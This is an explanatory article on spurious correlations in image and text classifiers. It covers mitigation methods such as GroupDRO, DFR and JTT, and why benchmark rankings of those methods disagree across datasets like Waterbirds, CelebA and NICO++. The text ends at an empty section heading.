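# Why spurious-correlation benchmarks disagree about which mitigation methods work, and what makes a benchmark valid

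## Spurious correlations, mitigation methods and how they are scored

A spurious correlation is an association between a cue and a label that holds in a classifier's training data but fails in other data the classifier is applied to. Neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays have relied on the metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their scans. Models that flag toxic comments have learned to treat mentions of a religion or a race as a sign of toxicity. Researchers have proposed many training procedures, called mitigation methods, to stop models from relying on such cues. They have also built benchmarks, each consisting of a dataset and a score, to rank these methods.

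Waterbirds is among the most widely used of these benchmarks, and it shows the problem in a simple form. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it from two existing photo collections. They cut birds out of one, pasted them onto landscapes from the other, and set a classifier the task of telling waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and the like) from landbirds. In the training images they put 95% of the waterbirds in front of an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. The 4,795 training images divide up like this:

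| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) report the four sizes in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, but they assign them to the groups in reverse order. The correct order follows from the 95% rule.

A model can reach 95.0% average accuracy on the training images while ignoring the bird. If it answers "landbird" whenever it detects land and "waterbird" whenever it detects water, it is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 images. It is wrong on the other 240, which are all the waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so its accuracy on each of those two groups is 0%.

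In the test set, unlike the training set, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so that there would be enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. The background-only model would classify 50% of these test images correctly. However, the "average accuracy" in Waterbirds results usually weights each combination's accuracy by its share of the training set, which brings the background-only model back to 95%. Real networks fall between the extremes. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, averaged 97.3% after ordinary training but reached only 60.0% on its worst combination.

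### Groups, ordinary training and the worst-group score

The annotated cue, here the background, is the attribute $a$. A group is the set of all examples that share one combination of label $y$ and attribute $a$, so Waterbirds has four. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

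The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is on one example. The 56 waterbirds on land supply 1.2% of the terms in this sum, so a model can misclassify them without increasing the sum much.

Mitigation methods aim at a different target, which follows from an assumption about how the test data may differ. Suppose that the training data are a mixture of groups in certain proportions, and that the test data are a mixture of the same groups in other proportions, unknown in advance. This change is called subpopulation shift. The cautious goal is a model whose loss stays low under the worst possible proportions. For any proportions, the expected loss is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. The worst case therefore puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, and the goal becomes

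$$f^* = \arg\min_{f}\; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(y, f(x))\right]$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups and $P_g$ the distribution of examples within group $g$. The matching score is worst-group accuracy: compute the model's accuracy in each group and report the lowest. The protection reaches as far as the list of groups and no further. A bird in front of a city street belongs to none of the four.

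Worst-group accuracy also does not measure false alarms. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) plotted it against other measures on several datasets and found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-class precision. A class's precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and worst-class precision is the lowest such share across classes. This tradeoff could matter a good deal in medical diagnosis.

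### How the methods work

ReWeight trains as usual but multiplies each example's loss by a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. With $w_i = N / N_{a_i,y_i}$ (training set size divided by group size), a waterbird on land has a weight of 85.6 and a landbird on land has a weight of 1.4. All four groups then carry the same total weight, and the background-only model scores 50% on the weighted training data. ReSample gets the same balance by drawing examples from each group equally often, so a quarter of all draws come from the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land.

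A cruder option is to discard images until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 images, and Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for the method. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that such balancing matched the most elaborate methods of the time.

When nobody has annotated the attribute, researchers can still balance the classes, but this is a much weaker remedy for a spurious correlation. If waterbirds and landbirds count equally, 95% of each still appear on their usual background, so the background-only model still scores 95%.

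GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, works on the worst-group objective directly. Sagawa and colleagues gave it a practical algorithm that keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, all summing to one, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a group $g$ and an example from it, and compute the model's loss on that example.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
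3. Update the model by gradient descent on that loss, with the step scaled by $q_g$.

GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with high loss as training proceeds. But a large network can fit every training image, which leaves no loss in any group for GroupDRO to act on. On the celebrity-photo dataset CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1% worst-group accuracy from GroupDRO under default settings, the same as from ERM. When they raised the penalty on large network weights to 1,000 times the default, GroupDRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%. GroupDRO's score therefore depends heavily on settings that are not part of its definition.

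They also compared GroupDRO with fixed weights. On Waterbirds and CelebA, fixed weights came fairly close to GroupDRO. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, fixed weights scored 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, while GroupDRO scored 77.7%.

Classifier re-training (CRT) comes from work on data in which a few classes supply most of the examples. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) split a network into the layers that turn an image into features and the last layer, which turns features into a label. They found that ordinary sampling gave the most generalizable features, and that the imbalance could be corrected afterwards. CRT therefore trains the whole network by ERM, freezes the feature layers, and retrains the last layer on class-balanced data. With $C$ classes and $n_y$ examples of class $y$, the chance of drawing a given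 example is $1/(C \times n_y)$ (*Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification With Stochastic Representations*, 2023). *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) still uses the balanced retraining but changes the loss used to learn the features.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) applies the same idea to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds by ERM and got 73.8% accuracy on the worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain gray, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on gray backgrounds. The network had learned what the birds look like, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. DFR replaces that layer with a new one, fit by logistic regression on held-out images with equal numbers from every group. A penalty pushes the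 weights of unhelpful features to zero, and the final layer averages ten fits on different balanced subsets.

The held-out images are normally the validation set, which other methods use only for tuning. This is an advantage on Waterbirds, because the validation set, like the test set, splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds. If waterbirds are as common in the validation set as in the training set, about 140 of its 1,199 images show a waterbird on land, compared with 56 in the training set. Even a last layer trained with only class balancing would learn from data in which the background no longer predicts the bird.

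Just Train Twice (JTT) is meant to find the rare groups without labels showing which training examples belong to them. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a network by ERM for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data), collect the training examples it gets wrong, and then train a final network on a dataset that repeats each of those examples many times. For Waterbirds they chose 60 epochs and 100 repeats. The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, a group that made up 19.1% of the error set but only 1.2% of the training data. Waterbirds on water were also overrepresented in the error set, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class, and removing them from it lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. JTT thus corrects for class imbalance as well as for the spurious correlation.

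LISA changes the inputs with a variant of Mixup, which trains on weighted blends of two random examples and of their labels. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) restricts which examples may be paired. With probability $p_{sel}$, LISA blends two examples with the same label and different attributes, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land, where the attribute is the background. Otherwise it blends two examples with the same attribute and different labels. In both cases, the background no longer reliably predicts the label.

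Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs training data from several environments in which the spurious correlation has different strengths. It looks for features on which the same last layer is optimal in every environment, and in practice adds a penalty to the training loss when that layer is not optimal in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues tested it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) on Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits tinted red or green, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. According to *Fishr* (2021), a random 25% of the labels are flipped, and color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test data. A model that uses only color averages 85% accuracy across the two training environments but scores 10% on the test data, while a model that uses only shape scores 75% in all three. IRM is meant to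 detect that the best use of color differs between the training environments while the best use of shape stays the same.

These methods make different demands on annotation:

| Method | Group labels in training data | Group labels in validation data |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | For tuning |
| ReWeight, ReSample | Yes, to balance groups | For tuning |
| GroupDRO | Yes | For tuning |
| CRT | None; balances classes | For tuning |
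| DFR | None | To train the last layer, and for tuning |
| JTT | None | For tuning |
| LISA | Yes, the attribute | For tuning |
| IRM | Yes, the environment | For tuning |

Tuning here means model selection, which is choosing the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and when to stop training. Researchers usually keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. A method that uses no group labels in training may therefore still need them for tuning. JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 86.7% to 62.5% when researchers select the version by average accuracy instead.

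### The standard datasets

Besides Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, seven datasets recur in the comparisons. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of them show blond men. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the attribute is gender.

Gender alone is a poor guide to hair colour in CelebA, whereas the background in Waterbirds is nearly a substitute for looking at the bird. By the proportions in Kirichenko and colleagues, 44% of the CelebA images show women who are not blond, 14% blond women, 41% men who are not blond and 1% blond men. Calling every woman blond and every man not blond would be right 55% of the time, while calling everyone not blond would be right 85% of the time. Blond hair is rare enough that a model already tends to predict "not blond", and gender only makes that prediction more or less likely. Researchers class both datasets as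 examples of spurious correlation, but they pose rather different problems.

Three more image datasets vary the setting of an object:

- MetaShift asks for cats or dogs, with cats more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors. It is small, at 2,276 training images, but its rarest group makes up 8.6% of them, against 1.2% in Waterbirds.
- NICO++ has 60 classes of objects, plants and animals in six contexts: autumn, dim, grass, outdoor, rock and water. In the version that Yang and colleagues prepared, combinations with fewer than 75 images are missing from the training data and appear only in validation and testing.
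- ImageNetBG takes nine broad classes from the ImageNet photo collection. Models train on the original pictures and face test pictures with mixed-up backgrounds. It has no attribute labels, so its "worst group" is simply the worst class.

CheXpert consists of chest X-rays from Stanford, and the model must predict whether a scan shows any abnormality. Its attribute combines the patient's race and gender. The two remaining datasets contain text. In CivilComments, the model predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the attributes record mentions of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. One comment can mention several, so the groups overlap. In MultiNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its attribute is the presence of negation words such as "never", which the sentence writers often used when asked for a contradiction.

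### SubpopBench

Papers that introduce a method usually test it on a few of these datasets, with their own tuning. SubpopBench, the software library that Yang and colleagues released with their study, tests many methods with the same procedure. The original version covers 20 methods and 12 datasets, including most of those above and additional medical ones. For each method and dataset, it tries 16 random hyperparameter settings, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and repeats the training with three random seeds. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models for the study.

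SubpopBench tests each method under three conditions: attributes are known in both the training and validation data, in the validation data only, or in neither. When training attributes are unknown, methods that rely on groups use classes instead. This can turn one method into another. When attributes are known in neither set, LISA's scores are identical to plain Mixup's on all 12 datasets.

The library also covers kinds of subpopulation shift other than spurious correlation, including rare classes, rare attributes and attributes absent from the training data. Yang and colleagues mark only four of their 12 datasets as containing a spurious correlation: Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and a set of X-rays pooled from two hospitals.

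Benchmarks can disagree about which method is best even when they follow a common procedure. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the published SubpopBench scores and found that DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++. A hospital team that suspects its classifier is recognizing the scanner instead of the disease has no published ranking for its own X-rays, only rankings for birds, celebrities and internet comments. Those rankings put different methods first, so the team still has to work out which one to use.

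## Published scores: how far the benchmarks disagree

DFR ranks first on Waterbirds but second-worst on NICO++, the most striking case in a wider comparison. For each pair of datasets in SubpopBench, Bell and colleagues correlated the methods' published worst-group accuracies on one dataset with those on the other. If two benchmarks measure the same ability, methods that score high on one should tend to score high on the other. The correlation was only mild between Waterbirds and CelebA, and it was negative between Waterbirds and NICO++.

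Their measure was Pearson's correlation coefficient. If method $i$ scores $x_i$ on one benchmark and $y_i$ on the other, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the mean scores over all methods, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The coefficient $r$ is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 when there is no linear relation. A method raises $r$ if its scores on the two benchmarks are both above average or both below, and lowers it if one is above and the other below.

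### Recalculating the correlations

The tables that Yang and colleagues published are detailed enough to redo the calculation. The relevant ones cover the setting in which group labels are available for both the training and the validation data. For this setting they report selecting models by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, which is meant to show each method at its best. The tables list 19 methods, including several that have not come up yet:

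- MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) pushes the network's features toward the same distribution in every group.
- LfF (learning from failure) trains a deliberately biased network next to the main one and uses it to reweight the main one's training.
- CBLoss and LDAM are loss functions designed for rare classes.
- ReWeightCRT is a version of CRT that reweights examples instead of resampling them.

Here are the worst-group accuracies of 11 of the 19 methods, in percent, with each method's rank among all 19 in parentheses:

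| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 91.0 (1) | 90.4 (1) | 23.7 (18) |
| LISA | 88.7 (2) | 86.5 (8) | 42.7 (tied 2) |
| ReWeight | 86.9 (3) | 89.7 (2) | 41.9 (5) |
| CBLoss | 86.2 (4) | 89.4 (3) | 37.8 (tied 12) |
| MMD | 83.9 (5) | 24.4 (19) | 40.7 (6) |
| CRT | 79.7 (6) | 87.2 (tied 6) | 43.3 (1) |
| GroupDRO | 78.6 (tied 7) | 89.0 (4) | 37.8 (tied 12) |
| ReWeightCRT | 78.4 (9) | 87.2 (tied 6) | 23.3 (19) |
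| LfF | 75.2 (13) | 53.0 (18) | 30.4 (17) |
| LDAM | 71.0 (18) | 59.6 (15) | 42.0 (4) |
| ERM | 69.1 (19) | 62.6 (14) | 37.6 (14) |

Across all 19 methods, the correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ is −0.15. It is negative only because of DFR, which is 12.5 points above the mean on Waterbirds and 14.1 points below the mean on NICO++. DFR adds about −176 to the numerator of the correlation, and the other 18 methods together add about +76. Dividing the total of −100 by the denominator of 661 gives −0.15.

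Without DFR, the correlation is +0.18. Leaving out the method that fits a pattern worst always strengthens the pattern, so this alone proves little. But leaving out any one of the other 18 methods instead gives a correlation between −0.26 and −0.11. ReWeightCRT did even worse than DFR on NICO++, but leaving it out alone barely changes the correlation because its Waterbirds score is almost exactly average. Without both methods, the correlation is +0.33.

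Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA have a correlation of 0.38, and again one method accounts for much of the disagreement. MMD ranks fifth on Waterbirds but scores only 24.4% on CelebA, 28.6 points below the next-lowest method. It contributes 41% of the variance in the CelebA scores. Removing MMD raises the correlation to 0.70, while removing any other single method leaves it between 0.31 and 0.41.

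Benchmarks can therefore disagree in two ways. The whole ranking may change, so that success on one benchmark does not predict success on the other, or most methods may keep roughly the same rank while one fails badly. In the second case, the ranking is still informative, and it is useful to ask why that method failed. DFR probably fails on NICO++ because it has to fit a last layer for 60 classes on at most 25 validation images per combination of class and context, though it ranks first there without group labels.

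The low scores should still count. A practitioner who chose DFR for its Waterbirds result and then applied it to a dataset like NICO++ would have chosen one of the two worst methods available. The recalculation shows that this problem applies more to DFR than to the other 18 methods.

### Is NICO++ saturated?

Bell and colleagues reject saturation as an explanation for the low correlations for Waterbirds and NICO++. If nearly every method scored close to the maximum on a benchmark, the remaining differences would be mostly noise and would not predict scores on another. Mean worst-group accuracy is 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, but the standard deviations are similarly large, at 6.2 and 5.8 points.

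The mean of 37.8% on NICO++ rules out a ceiling effect. The standard deviation is weaker evidence, because three methods (LfF, DFR and ReWeightCRT) account for 75% of the variance. The other 16 score between 36.7% and 43.3%, with a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, compared with 6.0 points for the same 16 methods on Waterbirds.

For comparison, a single method's standard deviation over three training runs on NICO++ reaches 2.7 points in the published tables. So NICO++ separates the three methods that failed from the rest, but it hardly separates the rest from one another. Low correlations with other benchmarks are therefore to be expected, even though no method is close to 100%. Bell and colleagues note, in discussing the limits of their tests, that outliers can influence a standard deviation.

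### Ranks instead of scores

Spearman's correlation is less sensitive to extreme scores. It replaces each score with its rank and then applies the same formula, so a method that finishes last by 20 points counts no more than one that finishes last by 0.1. The two coefficients compare as follows:

| Benchmarks | Methods included | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and NICO++ | All 19 | −0.15 | 0.16 |
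| | Without DFR | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| | Without DFR and ReWeightCRT | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Waterbirds and CelebA | All 19 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| | Without MMD | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| CelebA and MetaShift | All 19 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| | Without MMD | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Spearman's coefficient is higher than Pearson's in every row. For Waterbirds and NICO++ over all 19 methods, Pearson's is negative but Spearman's is positive, so the negative Pearson correlation does not mean that the two rankings are reversed.

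Ranks have a weakness too, because trivial differences in score can change them. GroupDRO ranks a full place above ERM on NICO++ with a lead of only 0.2 points. LDAM's move from 18th on Waterbirds to fourth on NICO++ lowers the rank correlation considerably, but on NICO++ only 4.2 points separate LDAM from the two methods tied for 12th. Reporting only one coefficient can mislead, because Pearson's is better for detecting that a method has collapsed and Spearman's is better for checking whether the rest of the order holds.

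The table also suggests that the kind of benchmark matters. Yang and colleagues class Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, but not NICO++, as containing a spurious correlation, and the rankings on those three agree moderately well. They measure the link between attribute and label with normalized mutual information, which is 0 when the attribute carries no information about the label and 1 when the two are perfectly correlated. It is 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.13 for MetaShift, 0.11 for CelebA and 0.04 for NICO++. The main disagreement is thus between Waterbirds, where the background strongly predicts the label, and NICO++, where the context carries very little information about it.

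### How uncertain is a correlation over 19 methods?

Nineteen methods are few for estimating a correlation. The usual way to get an approximate 95% interval is Fisher's transformation, which converts $r$ into a quantity whose error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With $n = 19$, the standard error is 0.25. For Waterbirds and NICO++, $r = -0.15$ gives $z = -0.15$, and the interval for $z$ runs from −0.64 to 0.34, which converts back to a correlation between −0.57 and 0.33. The data are compatible with a fairly strong negative relation, no relation, or a modest positive one.

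The interval for Waterbirds and CelebA is −0.09 to 0.71. It overlaps heavily with the interval for Waterbirds and NICO++, so we cannot conclude from these scores that Waterbirds agrees better with CelebA than with NICO++. Estimating a correlation near zero to within ±0.1 would require scores for almost 400 methods.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Fisher's formula assumes independent observations without extreme outliers, and the scores violate both conditions. Many of the methods are closely related, and some are equivalent on datasets without attribute labels. On ImageNetBG, for example, where the classes are already balanced, ERM, ReWeight and CBLoss all score 81.0%. The 19 methods are also not a random sample of possible methods, because researchers chose them for being well known.

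### The same analysis on WILDS

Bell and colleagues report similar disagreement in a second set of published results. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) introduced ten datasets with naturally occurring distribution shifts. The tasks include identifying animals in photographs from new camera locations, detecting tumors in tissue scans from new hospitals, and predicting new reviewers' star ratings. The paper compares ERM with GroupDRO, IRM and CORAL, which penalizes differences between domains (such as hospitals) in the means and covariances of the network's features.

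This gives four methods per dataset, except for GlobalWheat, a dataset of wheat images, which has only two (ERM and GroupDRO). Two points always lie on a straight line, so any correlation with GlobalWheat is exactly 1 or −1 if the two scores differ. With four points, a correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level only if its absolute value exceeds 0.95.

The scores also measure different things. Bell and colleagues describe them as worst-group accuracies, but only CivilComments and FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, are scored by accuracy on the worst group or region. Other datasets use average accuracy, average precision, or the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Four of the ten datasets show the range of results:

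| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (comments) | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Amazon (reviews) | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue scans) | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam (animal photos) | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |

ERM ranks last on CivilComments but first on all the other nine datasets except iWildCam. Calculated from the published scores, the correlations between CivilComments and each of the eight other datasets with results for all four methods are negative, ranging from about −0.4 to −0.8. None is statistically significant by itself.

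Koh and colleagues' explanation makes the pattern more convincing than the coefficients do. CivilComments is the only one of the ten datasets that is purely a subpopulation shift, where the worst group is a minority in the training data and giving it more weight helps. GroupDRO does this by design. CORAL and IRM did it because the implementation sampled minority examples more often, so their gains on CivilComments do not come from the penalties that define them. The other nine datasets test models on domains absent from the training data, such as new hospitals, later years or new code repositories. Giving a minority more weight does not help much there, so the benchmarks disagree in this case because they pose different problems.

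### What the choice of datasets conceals

Many papers that introduce a method could not have revealed the disagreement over DFR, because they leave out the datasets on which it appears. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a mitigation method based on generated images, compares competing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. On Waterbirds, DFR scores 92.9% and GroupDRO 89.9%. On CelebA, they score 88.3% and 88.9%, a difference within their standard deviations. A reader of this comparison would conclude that DFR is at least as good as GroupDRO, and would have no reason to expect a failure like the one on NICO++.

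The size of DFR's lead also depends on the source. On Waterbirds, DFR leads GroupDRO by 3.0 points in *SAGE* and by 12.4 points in the SubpopBench tables. GroupDRO scores 89.9% in *SAGE*, 11.3 points higher than in SubpopBench. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that papers introducing methods typically use different datasets, metrics, network architectures and training procedures, and that the reported improvements are often sensitive to these choices. Independent benchmark suites often give mixed results, and in some, plain ERM matches or beats the mitigation methods.

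### Why averaging does not settle it

Researchers commonly respond to conflicting benchmarks by averaging a method's scores across them. Bell and colleagues object that different benchmarks may measure different things, only some of which matter for the problem at hand. Averaging treats the disagreement as noise that will cancel out, but if the disagreement comes from real differences between the datasets, the average discards the information someone needs to choose a method.

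In the SubpopBench tables, DFR averages 67.8% over the 12 datasets and SqrtReWeight, a milder form of ReWeight, averages 67.4%. But DFR is 12.4 points better on Waterbirds, and SqrtReWeight is 16.3 points better on NICO++. Anyone whose data resembled one of these two datasets would have a strong reason to prefer one method, even though the averages are nearly equal.

ReWeight has the highest average, 70.8%, but it is not the best method on any of the 12 datasets and ranks 12th on MultiNLI. It can still be a sensible choice for someone who knows nothing about the data a model will face, because it is usually good and never does very badly. The average is a good guide for that person only if the 12 datasets are representative of the data the model might face, and nobody selected them for that purpose.

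Averaging raw scores also gives some datasets more influence than others. The methods' scores have a standard deviation of 17.9 points on CelebA and 2.9 on MetaShift, so CelebA affects the ranking of the averages far more.

Finally, some of the figures behind the published averages are not worst-group accuracies. In Yang and colleagues' overall table, the column for Living17, a dataset of animal photographs, repeats the average accuracies. The columns for a set of clinical notes and for the X-rays pooled from two hospitals also differ from the worst-group accuracies in the separate tables for those datasets. If all three columns are replaced with the worst-group figures, the top method changes to GroupDRO, which averages 63.9%, just ahead of ReWeight at 63.5%.

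This matters most on the hospital X-rays, where the label is pneumonia and the attribute is the hospital. Of the datasets in SubpopBench, this is the closest to the case of a classifier that recognizes the scanner instead of the disease. LISA ranks second on Waterbirds and fifth in the published averages. The overall table lists it at 48.9% on these X-rays, but its worst-group accuracy on them is 0.0%. The best method, ReWeightCRT, reaches 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points over three runs.

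## Repeated runs: how labels, tuning and small groups change the ranking

The scores compared so far come from a single protocol, which gave methods attribute labels for all the data and used worst-group accuracy on the test set to choose which version of a model to report. Yang and colleagues also ran the same methods on the same datasets with fewer labels and a different selection rule, so their tables show how much a ranking changes when the data stay the same.

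### Taking the attribute labels away

IRM and MMD cannot run without attribute labels for the training data, which leaves 17 methods. Here are the worst-group accuracies of seven of them, with attribute labels everywhere and with none at all:

| Method | Waterbirds, labels | Waterbirds, none | CelebA, labels | CelebA, none | NICO++, labels | NICO++, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 91.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 23.7 | 38.0 |
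| LISA | 88.7 | 77.5 | 86.5 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 30.0 |
| ReWeight | 86.9 | 71.9 | 89.7 | 69.6 | 41.9 | 25.0 |
| CRT | 79.7 | 76.3 | 87.2 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 33.3 |
| GroupDRO | 78.6 | 73.1 | 89.0 | 68.3 | 37.8 | 31.1 |
| ReSample | 77.7 | 70.0 | 87.4 | 74.1 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| ERM | 69.1 | 69.1 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 37.6 | 35.0 |

Without labels, DFR rises from second-worst to best on NICO++, and ERM beats every other method in the table except DFR. ReWeight falls from fifth to last on NICO++ and from third to eleventh on Waterbirds.

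DFR's recovery also reverses the disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++. The correlations below cover the same 17 methods throughout:

| Attribute labels available in | DFR on NICO++ | Correlation | Correlation without DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation data | 23.7 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| Validation data only | 39.3 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Neither | 38.0 | 0.39 | −0.12 |

DFR scores 12 to 15 points above the mean on Waterbirds in every setting, so the sign of the correlation with NICO++ depends on DFR's result there. Neither the positive correlations nor the negative one is strong evidence of whether the two benchmarks agree. With 17 methods, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.39 runs from −0.11 to 0.73, and the scores of the other 16 methods are barely correlated.

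### Why DFR does worse with more information

Surprisingly, DFR loses 14 points when it gains labels, probably because of how it balances its data. It balances the validation images over all 360 combinations of class and context in NICO++ when it has labels, but only over the 60 classes when it doesn't.

The validation set should hold 25 images per combination, or 9,000 in total, but it holds 8,726, so some combinations have fewer. If DFR balances the set by discarding images until every combination is as small as the smallest, and the smallest has five, it would fit its last layer on 1,800 images. That is 30 per class, out of roughly 145 available.

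Two comparisons support this explanation. ReWeight also balances over combinations of class and context, but it does so on the 62,657 training images, and its average accuracy is nearly the same with labels (85.7%) as without (85.8%). Balancing over many groups therefore does not noticeably lower average accuracy when there is enough data. DFR's average accuracy is 75.6% with labels and 82.5% without them for the training data, so the loss extends well beyond a single group.

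The effect also recurred across networks when Yang and colleagues ran DFR on NICO++ from 11 sets of pretrained weights. DFR scored lower with labels than without in ten cases and the same in one, averaging 22.5% with labels and 34.0% without.

A result on clinical notes fits this explanation less well. DFR's worst-group accuracy there is 6.7% with full labels and 67.3% with validation labels only. The dataset has four groups. If its validation data have the same proportions as its training data, balancing over groups would leave about 540 examples and balancing over classes about 610, a difference too small to explain the gap in accuracy. A direct test on NICO++ would keep the labels fixed and vary only the number of images per combination.

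### Tuning as part of the method

The settings with and without labels also differ in how they select models, and researchers in a neighboring field had already found that selection can decide a comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied methods meant for test domains that are absent from the training data. They built DomainBed, a library with nine methods and seven datasets, and compared three ways of choosing hyperparameters:

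- Hold back part of each training domain and choose the model with the best accuracy on these parts combined.
- Leave out one training domain at a time, measure accuracy on it, and choose the settings with the best average.
- Choose by accuracy on data from the test domain. This is called oracle selection, because nobody could do it in practice, and DomainBed allows it only 20 looks at the test domain per method.

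On Colored MNIST, choosing a model by its accuracy on held-back data leads to the wrong choice, because a model that uses only color scores 85% and one that uses only shape scores 75%. Leaving out one environment at a time gives the same 85% for color and the same wrong choice. Only the oracle shows that color fails in the test data. A method could therefore learn to use shape under some settings and still score badly because the selection rule discards those settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a selection rule is incomplete.

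They also found that carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the published state of the art. On four datasets its average accuracy exceeded the best earlier result by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Part of that margin may come from the network, since they used a ResNet-50 and much of the earlier work on two of these datasets used the smaller ResNet-18. But this supports their point that differences in setup can be mistaken for differences between methods. In the same line of work, Idrissi and colleagues later found that simple data balancing competes with elaborate methods.

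DomainBed repeated its entire study three times, with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits each time, and trained 45,900 networks in total. SubpopBench repeats only the best setting from its hyperparameter search, so its error bars don't include the random variation from the search itself.

### The selection rule by itself

SubpopBench allows a cleaner test of selection than the comparison with and without labels. Eight of its methods make no use of attribute labels in training. For these, the only intended difference between the setting with full labels and the setting with validation labels is that the first selects on test data and the second on validation data. Both use worst-group accuracy. Three of the eight are new here: BSoftmax adjusts the loss for class frequencies, CVaRDRO gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss, and Focal gives less weight to examples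 the model already classifies well. On NICO++ the scores are:

| Method | Worst group, selected on test data | Worst group, selected on validation data | Average accuracy, test data | Average accuracy, validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 42.7 | 30.0 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| LDAM | 42.0 | 26.7 | 82.8 | 84.7 |
| BSoftmax | 40.4 | 29.4 | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| JTT | 40.0 | 32.2 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| ERM | 37.6 | 40.0 | 84.5 | 85.3 |
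| CVaRDRO | 36.7 | 31.7 | 83.6 | 84.4 |
| Focal | 36.7 | 29.4 | 83.8 | 85.1 |
| LfF | 30.4 | 28.3 | 78.3 | 78.5 |

ERM rises from fifth to first, and LDAM falls from second to last. Every method's average accuracy goes up slightly. The models chosen on validation data do worse only on whichever small group has the lowest accuracy.

ERM's gain is possible because SubpopBench picks the setting with the best single run and then trains it again. A setting that scored best by luck tends to do worse the second time, so selection on the test data doesn't always give the highest score.

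On Waterbirds, the same change of rule shifts none of the eight methods' scores by more than 1.0 point. Its validation set has only four groups, and even the rarer ones probably contain more than a hundred images, so validation scores predict test scores well. On NICO++, the rule uses the lowest of about 360 accuracies, each measured on 25 images or fewer.

### A rerun with different winners

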